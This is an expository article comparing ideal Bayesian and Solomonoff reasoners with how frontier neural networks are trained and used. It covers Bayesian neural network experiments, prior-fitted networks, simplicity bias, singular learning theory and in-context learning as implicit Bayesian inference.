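Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Current systems can use more computation on a hard problem by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 100 billion operations per token, not counting attention, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10¹⁵ operations. The model has three settings for reasoning length, which DeepSeek produced by penalizing length to different degrees during reinforcement learning. In the company's tests of reasoning and knowledge, the settings had token limits of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000.

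Solomonoff's predictor has no such settings, because its definition includes the output of every program, however long the program runs. Levin search is more like a language model, since it too finds more solutions when given more time. But it tries programs in a fixed order, while a language model writes whatever steps its training has made probable.

Models also use tools. To search the web or run a program, a model writes a request in a set format. It produces this request like any other text, token by token from its probabilities, whereas AIXI would first compare the expected rewards of all its possible actions. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at once to train and test models on such tasks.

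The ideal reasoner uses its entire history without loss, but a language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context can hold a million tokens. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. DeepSeek reduces the computation by compressing earlier text. In about half the layers, attention condenses every four tokens into one entry and uses only 1,024 of the resulting 250,000 entries. In the rest, it condenses every 128 tokens into one entry, leaving about 7,800. Only the last 128 tokens are also available uncompressed. A model can't use information that is in neither its context nor its weights unless a tool retrieves it. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff as May 2026.

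The table below compares the two designs.

| | Ideal reasoner | Frontier system, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | Every program for a fixed universal computer | Every setting of one network's weights |
| Prior | Weight halves with each added bit of program length | None written down; the architecture, starting weights, training method and data create an inductive bias |
| Updating | Bayes' rule after every observation | Gradient descent during training; afterwards only the context changes |
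| Averaging over hypotheses | All programs that fit the data, weighted by posterior | One set of weights; any averaging has to happen inside the network's calculations |
| Memory | The complete history | The weights, plus a limited and partly compressed context |
| Choice of action | AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward | The system samples tokens, including tool requests, from probabilities that training has shaped |
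| Use of computation | Unlimited for every prediction | Roughly fixed per token, with more tokens for harder problems |

### The posterior over weights

A Bayesian could keep the neural network and change only the training. Each setting w of the weights would then be a hypothesis with a prior probability p(w), and the data D would give it a posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

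To predict an output y for a new input x, the Bayesian would average over all settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Standard pretraining searches for a single w with a low loss, often with a mild penalty on large weights, and evaluates neither integral. Such a penalty can act as a prior. If training minimizes the total log loss minus log p(w), it is searching for the peak of the posterior, but it still discards the rest of the distribution.

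The coin example shows the risk of keeping only one hypothesis. After three heads, the two-headed coin is the most probable hypothesis, with a posterior of 8/11. A predictor that kept only this hypothesis would be certain of another head. If a tail came up, its loss would be infinite, while the mixture would lose 2.9 bits. The two predictions get closer with more data, and after ten heads the mixture gives another head a probability of 0.9985. Nobody knows how closely the two would agree for a network with trillions of weights, since many different settings may fit its training data about equally well.

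Developers use one setting of the weights because using many would take too much computation and storage. The tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the denominator in Bayes' rule, which sums over every possible setting, usually makes the posterior intractable. Even if each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion settings. Researchers can avoid the sum by drawing a sample of settings from the posterior and averaging their predictions, but each sampled setting is a complete network that they have to find, store and run.

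### Tests of Bayesian neural networks

Researchers including David MacKay and Radford Neal argued for Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s. Researchers could not determine whether accurate Bayesian averaging helps modern networks until much later, because the usual approximations were too crude.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported a discouraging answer. They noted that, as of early 2020, no company had publicized a deployment of Bayesian neural networks. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They averaged 27 networks sampled by a method that adds carefully chosen noise to gradient descent. They also varied a "temperature" T, which sharpens or flattens the posterior:

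$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, counts the same evidence more than once. In the coin example, setting T to 1/2 raises the posterior probability of the two-headed coin from 0.73 to 0.88.

At T = 1, the averaged networks did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, which classified 92.22% of the test images correctly. Temperatures below 1/10 gave much better predictions, and even at T = 1/10,000 the averaged networks beat the single network. On a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

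If the model and prior were right and the sampling accurate, overcounting the evidence shouldn't help on average. Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampling on artificial data generated from the prior, and T = 1 gave the best results, which suggests that the sampling worked. The prior seemed more likely to be at fault. It gave every weight an independent bell-shaped distribution, and a typical network drawn from it put almost all the images into the same few categories. But overcounting still helped when they changed the width of the distribution.

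Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) suggested another cause in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They argued that the usual priors can greatly overestimate how often labels are wrong or ambiguous in carefully labelled datasets such as CIFAR. A lower temperature may therefore express what researchers actually believe about the labels.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used far more computing power to get a better sample. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the current weights as the position of a particle and simulates its motion across the posterior, using the entire training set at every step. They ran it on 512 of Google's specialized AI processors. On CIFAR-10 they kept 720 sampled networks, each of which took 70,248 steps. The calculation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the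 data, compared with 200 for the single network that Wenzel and colleagues trained.

In this test, Bayesian averaging at T = 1 did well:

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Average of 50 ordinary networks | 88.49% | 76.99% |

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of the images. The effect disappeared when they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation. Augmentation accounts well for the image results, but the film-review result is harder to explain. Wenzel and colleagues write that their review model used none of the tricks that interfere with Bayes' rule, yet it did best at a low temperature. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 worked best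 on the same task, but they used a narrower prior and a different sampler.

The accuracy figures also aren't strictly comparable. Both teams used versions of the same network, but Izmailov and colleagues left out augmentation and trained on only 40,960 images. Wenzel and colleagues got 92.22% from a single network trained with augmentation, which is higher than anything in the table. A practitioner could still reasonably conclude that augmentation improved accuracy more than Bayesian averaging did, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

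The weak result on corrupted images is more troubling for the Bayesian ideal. People often recommend Bayesian methods for unfamiliar conditions, yet the most accurate sample of the posterior lost its whole advantage when the researchers added noise and other distortions to the photographs. The theorems allow this because Bayes' rule is optimal only relative to the hypotheses and prior it is given, and this prior didn't account for such distortions.

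These experiments used small networks, and the same method would be infeasible for a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining passes through its data about once, so if one posterior sample again took 70,000 full passes, it would use about as much compute as 70,000 pretraining runs. Averaging the predictions of a few dozen ordinary networks takes far less compute and, according to Izmailov and colleagues, approximates the Bayesian predictions better than some methods that are called Bayesian. It would still multiply the compute needed to train and run a frontier model by a few dozen. The 2026 pipelines of DeepSeek-V4 and Instella-MoE both end with a single set of weights.

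### Prior-fitted networks

A network with a single set of weights can still make Bayesian predictions if its developers train it on the right examples. Suppose they simulate 6,400 draws from the drawer with three fair coins and one two-headed coin, and toss the coin four times after each draw. On average, 2,200 of the draws begin with three heads, and 1,900 of those continue with a fourth. A network trained on log loss to predict the fourth toss from the first three will do best if, after three heads, it assigns heads a probability of 1,900/2,200, or 19/22, which is also what Bayes' rule gives. The network reaches this probability without calculating a posterior for either kind of coin.

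Prior-fitted networks apply this idea to realistic problems. Developers write a program that invents datasets, which amounts to choosing a prior over the processes that might generate data. They then train a network to predict hidden entries in each invented dataset D from the visible ones. If p is the exact Bayesian prediction and q is the network's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, D)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

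The network can't affect the first part. The second part is zero when q matches p and positive otherwise, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. In this method, called amortised inference, the developers train the network once, and each new dataset then needs only a single pass through it.

The best-known example is TabPFN, introduced in 2023, which makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Its synthetic tables come largely from random networks of cause and effect, in which some columns influence others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that training used about 130 million tables. A user supplies a new table with some labels missing, and TabPFN predicts them without changing its weights. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (2026) applies a later version, TabPFN-2.5, to just 1,550 observations.

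*TabCUQ* (2026) notes that a trained network may miss the exact Bayesian prediction because its architecture can't express it, the training data were finite or the optimization was imperfect. Even an exact match helps only if the prior is suitable. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the method works on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior. One 2026 study of radioactive half-lives describes TabPFN as mainly suited to tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, although *Shaping the Prior* (2026) reports that a related model handles 500,000 rows. That paper still calls ensembles of decision trees, an older method, the dominant baseline for tables.

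It is also unclear how much of the success comes from a well-chosen prior. *Shaping the Prior* notes that the second version of TabPFN changed both the prior and the architecture, so nobody can credit the improvement to the prior alone. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites work showing that models trained on real tables can compete with those trained on synthetic ones, and that further training on real tables improved TabPFN. Training on real tables may well improve predictions, but the prior is then no longer known, so there is no exact Bayesian answer to check the network against. The same is true of language models, because their training documents weren't drawn from a prior that anyone could write down.

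## Does neural network training favour simple explanations?

Nobody writes a prior for an ordinary neural network, yet such networks often predict well on data they weren't trained on, so something in them or their training must favour some explanations over others. A 2016 experiment made this harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, so a frog might be labelled a truck. According to *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020), networks still learned to fit these labels with only a moderate increase in computation. They did so by memorizing the labels, and learned nothing that helped with new images.

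A network that can memorize arbitrary labels could also fit the correct labels and then get every new image wrong. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to sort 100 new images into two classes, and a large network can produce practically any of them while fitting its training data perfectly. Yet training on real labels leads to one of the very few that are nearly right. The fit to the training data can't explain this, because the network could fit that data equally well and sort the new images in almost any other way.

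### The volume argument

One explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. If many settings of the weights compute simple functions and few compute complicated ones, random weights will usually give a simple function.

A single unit is enough to show this. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Let w₁ and w₂ each be −1, 0 or 1, and let c be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, which makes 36 settings. The unit always outputs 1 in 12 of them and always outputs 0 in another 12. Twelve other functions, such as "1 unless both inputs are 1", have one setting each. Two functions have none, including XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

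Now suppose the training data give an output of 1 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10. Only two functions fit, "always 1" and "1 unless both inputs are 1". Drawing settings at random until one fits gives "always 1" with probability 12/13. Bayesian updating gives the same probability if every setting is equally likely beforehand. The universal prior favours short programs for a similar reason, since a short program leaves the rest of a long bit string free to vary.

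Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the argument on a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, one output and about 2,000 weights. Seven binary inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

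They expected the probability of a function f to obey a bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here a and b are constants that don't depend on f, and K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. For K̃, they mostly used a measure related to file compression, applied to the list of the function's 128 outputs. The bound has nearly the same form as the universal prior, but it only limits how probable a complicated function can be. It doesn't prove that simple functions are common, so they had to check that by counting.

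All the high-probability functions were simple by this measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They extrapolated most of that range, because they couldn't measure probabilities far below one in ten billion with ten billion samples, but a standard curve with no adjustable parameters fitted the part they could measure. They found a similar pattern in a four-layer image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using a different measure of complexity.

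### Weakening the bias

Even if random networks favour simple functions, that may not be why trained networks predict well. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing whether the predictions change. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using networks whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh. In these networks, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. They compared distribution widths of 1 and 8 in ten-layer networks, again with seven binary inputs. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points.

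The networks with the weaker bias towards simple functions made many more mistakes when the true function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complicated. A learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function at a width of 8. This wasn't enough to favour simple functions overall, because complicated ones vastly outnumber them. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a slightly weaker bias, a function of complexity 20 is about 10¹⁹ times as probable as one of complexity 100. But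 the functions of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20, so a random draw will almost always be complicated. The standard networks had a bias close to 2⁻ᴷ.

A developer could instead forbid complicated functions outright. Mingard and colleagues tried this by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. If the limit was below the complexity of the true function, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. If it was above, the unbiased learner made more errors as the limit rose, while the error of the strongly biased network hardly changed. A soft preference for simplicity therefore works about as well as the best hard limit, and the developer doesn't need to know the true function's complexity in advance.

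Like any inductive bias, the preference for simple functions makes some other functions harder to learn. With the strong bias, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the true one. Averaged over every possible true function, the biased and unbiased learners do equally badly. The bias also depends on design choices. Widening the spread of the initial weights weakened it in tanh networks but barely affected it in networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. "Simple" here means simple for a given architecture, which need not mean having a short program. For example, XOR has a very short program, but no setting of the single unit above computes it.

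### Gradient descent and the posterior

Developers train neural networks with gradient descent, usually in a form called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a random batch of examples. Drawing random weights until a network happened to fit the data would take far too long. The volume argument therefore explains trained networks only if SGD arrives at each function about as often as random drawing would.

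Two analyses from 2017 gave a reason to expect training to favour simple explanations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a different batch of data, so its steps are noisy. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* notes that if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would draw samples from a posterior over the weights, at a temperature set by the amount of noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* considers training with a fixed step size, where the weights move towards a low point of the loss and then bounce around it. With suitable settings, the weights visited while bouncing approximate samples from the posterior near that point. Neither result covers ordinary training of a large network, because the noise isn't equal in all directions, developers shrink the steps as training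 goes on, and sampling around one low point doesn't show how often training would reach a different one.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues directly measured how often SGD finds each function. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images until it made no errors, then recorded how it labelled 100 test images. Each pattern of 100 labels counted as one function. They repeated this a million times from different random weights.

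The Bayesian side of the comparison is the probability that random weights give the same function, given that they fit the training images. Nobody can sample this directly, so the researchers approximated it with a Gaussian process, a formula that is exact for an infinitely wide network, and drew a million samples. The SGD runs and the Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A typical function's probabilities in the two sets were within a factor of ten of each other, whereas the average probability over all 2¹⁰⁰ functions is about 10⁻³⁰. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

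Mingard and colleagues got broadly similar results with pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that SGD behaves to a first approximation like a Bayesian sampler, and that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts. Smaller differences remained. For instance, adding a standard component called max-pooling to an image network made the best function they found more probable under both methods.

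The agreement is impressive but covers less than it appears to. Mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so how often each of the 100 images is misread largely predicts the probabilities of all 913 functions. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the same images are hard for both methods. Mingard and colleagues could measure only the functions that SGD finds, and they call its behaviour on the rest a conjecture. All the tasks had two classes, and both methods solved them well.

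The networks were small, too. The digit network has about 1.9 million weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 800,000 times as many. A language model also never reaches zero error on its training text, so the functions that fit the data perfectly are the wrong set to count. The bias towards simple functions may well carry over to frontier models, but these experiments don't show how closely those models' training matches a posterior.

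### Singular learning theory

Counting functions works only for tiny networks. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to calculate how much posterior probability surrounds a given solution. Its central quantity is the free energy F. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to e^(−F), so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For n training examples,

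$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

L is the average log loss of the best weights in the region, using natural logarithms. The learning coefficient λ measures how tightly the weights have to be set. Near the solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε.

If a model has one weight w and its excess loss is w², the acceptable weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, they lie between −∜ε and ∜ε, so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing to λ, so λ can be far lower than half the number of weights.

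Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 50, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 200.

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 455 | 1,482 |
| 100,000 | 11,576 | 12,303 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,691 | 102,763 |

The posterior favours the simple solution until there are about 182,000 examples, when the other solution's better fit starts to outweigh its larger λ. If two solutions fit equally well, the posterior always favours the one with the smaller λ once there are enough examples. If their λ values are 3 and 5, the odds in favour of the simpler one after a thousand examples are about a million to one, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

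This looks like a trade-off between fit and program length, and the two trade-offs are connected. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge applied the theory to Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Turing used to define computation. They replaced each symbol in a machine's code with a probability distribution over symbols, so that the codes form a continuous space, as a network's weights do. They then related λ to Kolmogorov complexity. If a short program takes up only part of a long code, the unused symbols can vary without changing the output, so λ is small.

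But a small λ doesn't imply a short program. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, compare machines with the same number of states and symbols, whose codes all have the same length. Two machines that give identical answers can have different values of λ, depending on how errors in reading the code affect the result. A machine that corrects such errors as it runs can tolerate more disturbance, which lowers an upper bound on its λ. Error correction usually makes a program longer, so a longer program can have a smaller λ, and the posterior may prefer it to a shorter, less robust one.

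In Solomonoff induction, the penalty for a 100-bit program stays at 100 bits however much data arrives, whereas the penalty λ ln n keeps rising because more data require the weights to be set more precisely. The coefficient λ also depends on the task and on which inputs are common, while a string's Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the string and the universal machine.

Murfet and Troiani call the formula a starting point and expect the terms it leaves out to matter for programs. A larger limitation in practice is that the formula describes the Bayesian posterior, so it applies to a network trained by gradient descent only to the extent that the training process samples from that posterior.

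### Is deep learning cheap Solomonoff induction?

In 2024, several researchers debated a bolder version of the volume argument online. On this view, a large network roughly approximates a universal computer with limited running time, and its weights act as the program. Simple explanations correspond to exponentially more weight settings, just as they correspond to more bit strings in Solomonoff's theory. Fitting the network to data by local search would then approximate Solomonoff induction with very little computation.

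The main objection was that local search is a different algorithm from conditioning a prior on data. A Bayesian gives weight to a good hypothesis wherever it lies, but gradient descent can reach it only through a series of small changes, none of which makes the predictions much worse. If no such path exists, gradient descent won't find the solution, however large the region around it is.

Parity is the standard example of a simple rule that gradient descent can fail to learn. Suppose each training example consists of 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. A Bayesian who considers all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets equally likely rules out about half of those remaining with each example, so slightly more than 100 examples are enough. Simple linear algebra finds the subset just as well. But a guess that gets the subset right except for one bit predicts the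 label no better than chance, so the gradient provides almost no information about which bits are in the subset. Under suitable assumptions, gradient descent provably fails on large parity problems.

Defenders of the comparison accepted that what training can find matters as well as what the prior favours, and described their account as a simplified first approximation. They also replied that a system trained by local search needn't solve problems by local search. A language model that has learned some mathematics could recognize a parity problem and solve it with linear algebra. That seems right, but the system then succeeds because of methods it learned from other data, and the resemblance between its training and Solomonoff induction doesn't help explain its success.

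Another objection was that nobody had shown that Bayesian inference over a network's weights predicts well. The success of SGD is weak evidence that it does if the two are different algorithms. Izmailov and colleagues tested Bayesian inference using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that the posterior average beat a single network on ordinary photographs but not on corrupted ones.

Critics also questioned the comparison between networks and programs. A network does a fixed amount of work in each pass, so it resembles a circuit more than a program. A short program can run for a very long time, and there may be no small circuit that does the same job. The closest ideal for a network may therefore be a prior that favours small circuits rather than short programs.

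The results of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they come from tasks on which SGD does well. In digit recognition, a slightly better guess gives slightly better predictions, so SGD can reach a good solution by many paths. SGD and the posterior could agree closely on digit recognition and still differ on parity.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Researchers can also look inside trained networks to find out what training favours. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs. He presents this account of deep learning as a hypothesis that others had proposed before him, and says that the ideas behind it are widespread among researchers at leading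 AI companies but rarely set out in full in one place.

His clearest example is a small Transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trains on perhaps 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets all of these right, but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly jumps to nearly 100%, an effect researchers call grokking.

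Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to represent each number as an angle on a circle, and it used trigonometric identities to add the angles. To choose an answer, it scored each candidate c for the numbers a and b with terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for several whole numbers k. For the correct c every term equals 1, while for a wrong one the terms partly cancel. Disabling parts of the network confirmed that it depends on this method.

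Memorizing the training pairs had already brought the loss almost to its minimum, so a better fit to the data can't explain the change. Furman acknowledges that the pressure came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that the experimenters had added. Grokking shows that training can replace memorized answers with a compact algorithm, but it is weaker evidence that gradient descent does so without such a penalty.

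In a larger network that classifies photographs, Chris Olah and colleagues found detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies that feed into a detector for cars. Furman takes such cases and the random-label experiment as signs that training generally favours simple explanations. Training can find a compact explanation for the real labels of images, but the network has to memorize random labels because they have none.

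*Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (2026) reports that, in networks with binary values, training loss generally correlates more closely with an estimate of algorithmic complexity than with entropy, a standard statistical measure of disorder. This correlation is consistent with the idea that learning compresses data, but it doesn't show that training picks the simplest solution that fits the data.

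Researchers have fully explained very few networks, and Furman concedes that current methods account for only a small part of a real language model. He compares this to studying a games console by probing single transistors, which would look like a mess even though the console runs programs. That could be why a program might be hard to see in a network, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a messy network is not evidence for or against it.

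Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not imply the full Bayesian picture. The network that learned modular addition ended up with one algorithm, and it could have done so without keeping a list of alternatives, weighting them by length or averaging their predictions.

Furman himself points to two unsolved problems. One is how to define a program inside a network. Weights change continuously, so a network that runs one algorithm can gradually become a network that runs another, with no obvious point where the first program becomes the second. He hopes singular learning theory can help, because a network can gain or lose parts gradually as its weights change in directions that don't affect its output.

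The other problem is speed, because known methods of searching for short programs take exponential time and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. Furman speculates that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space and that simple programs lie on the way to more complex ones, which would let training build a solution piece by piece. This would explain why gradient descent works on images and language, whose patterns have parts that are useful on their own, and why it fails on parity, where the parts are useless until all of them are in place.

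## Do language models follow Bayes' rule when they learn from a prompt?

A trained network's single algorithm could itself be Bayesian inference. Even with fixed weights, the network could assign probabilities to several hypotheses about the text and revise them with each new token. The natural place to look for this is in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

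*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and that Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". "A physicist" would also be true, and the prompt doesn't say that the task is to give nationalities, so the model must have picked up the task from the two examples.

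### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

There is a mathematical reason to expect something Bayesian here. Suppose that each training sequence x comes from some task θ. Nature picks the task with probability P(θ), and the task produces the sequence with probability P(x | θ). The model sees only the sequence. If it gives the sequence probability q(x), its average log loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\big[-\log_2 q(x)\big] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 q(x)$$

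where P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ), summed over all tasks. The tasks drop out of the right-hand side because q(x) can't depend on something the model never sees. P(x) is the Bayesian mixture over tasks, with the frequency of each task in training as its prior. As in the loss for prior-fitted networks, the only part that q can change is D_KL(P ‖ q), which is zero when q equals P, so the best possible model is this mixture.

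Take two coins, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time and one that does so 1/4 of the time. Someone picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. After one head, the posterior probability of the first coin is 3/4, so the mixture predicts another head with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. A model that gives the second head a probability q has an average loss, in the cases where the first toss was a head, of

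$$-\tfrac{5}{8}\log_2 q - \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected loss is lowest at q = 5/8, where it equals 0.954 bits. A model that assumes the more likely coin was tossed and predicts 3/4 has an expected loss of 1.009 bits, slightly more than if it ignored the first toss and predicted 1/2. Training on log loss therefore penalizes predictions based only on the most probable hypothesis, even though no one specifies that there are two coins.

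*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for networks with a memory. It describes the result as amortised inference, the idea behind prior-fitted networks. If the tasks were random programs for a universal computer, the best model would be Solomonoff's predictor. Legg, a co-author, had helped define intelligence using Solomonoff's prior.

A real network only approximates the mixture. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) notes that an exact match would require sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. The average loss also weights each sequence by how often it occurs. If a prompt makes up one billionth of the training data, a model can lose 10 bits more than the mixture on that prompt and raise its average loss by only a hundred-millionth of a bit. Training therefore does very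 little to make the model Bayesian on rare prompts.

### From coins to documents

Xie and colleagues applied the argument to language. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their model, each document's author first picks a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography, which tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between hidden states, which produce the words. To predict such documents well, a language model has to infer the concept from the opening words.

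A prompt made of separate examples is very improbable under the pretraining distribution, because biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The usual theorems about Bayesian learning don't cover data of this kind. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still finds the right concept if each example provides more evidence for it than the joins between examples can cancel. Suppose an example typically favours the biography concept over a rival by 3 bits, and each join cancels at most 1 bit. If the two concepts start out equally probable, ten examples raise the odds to at least 2²⁰, or about a million to one.

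The proof assumes that the language model fits its pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept in the prompt occurs in pretraining. It explains how a prompt can lead the model to perform a task it learned in pretraining, but it doesn't cover new tasks.

Xie and colleagues also trained networks on a small artificial dataset they designed. Both Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a memory from one token to the next, learned from examples in the prompt, and the latent concepts in the training data were crucial for this. Two other results fit the theory less well. The networks were sensitive to the order of the examples, and larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Training puts only weak pressure on how networks handle rare prompts, which would explain the second result, since two models can be equally close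 to the mixture on ordinary documents and still differ a good deal on prompts.

### Tests with known answers

A clean test needs artificial data drawn from a known prior. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, with a different unknown bias for each sequence. The Bayesian answer is Laplace's rule, which depends only on the number of heads and tails. An efficient predictor would therefore be in the same state after heads then tails as after tails then heads, and its possible states would form a grid. When they plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, they found a strikingly similar grid. They caution that different training runs can produce different internal states, and that good predictions aren't guaranteed on sequences longer than those in training. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits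 a 2020 study by Mikulik and colleagues with the first targeted comparison between trained predictors of this kind and exact Bayesian ones.

Matching predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because different beliefs can lead to the same next prediction. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and so does someone who knows that it has either two heads or two tails. But the second person expects every later toss to match that one. Aswadi and colleagues use this difference to test a trained Transformer. They have it continue a sequence of tosses many times, feeding each sampled toss back in, and record the share of heads in each completed sequence. The shares would cluster around one half in the fair-coin case and would all be near 0 or 1 in the other. The spread of the shares shows the posterior that the network's predictions imply.

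They tried this on a Transformer trained on coins whose biases were uniformly distributed. With an empty prompt, the recovered distribution closely matched the uniform prior. With a prompt of 32 tosses, 5 of them heads, it closely matched the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18. On this simple task, the network behaves as if it has the right prior and updates it correctly.

### Belief states inside a Transformer

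Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior inside the network. They trained Transformers on data from small machines with hidden states. To explain the theory, they use a machine that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point should give each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must have been the random bit, so the observer now knows the position.

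The set of probabilities over hidden states is called a belief state. In general, if η is the current belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief state after seeing x is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For one of the machines that Shai and colleagues used in training, the belief states an observer can reach form an intricate fractal inside that triangle.

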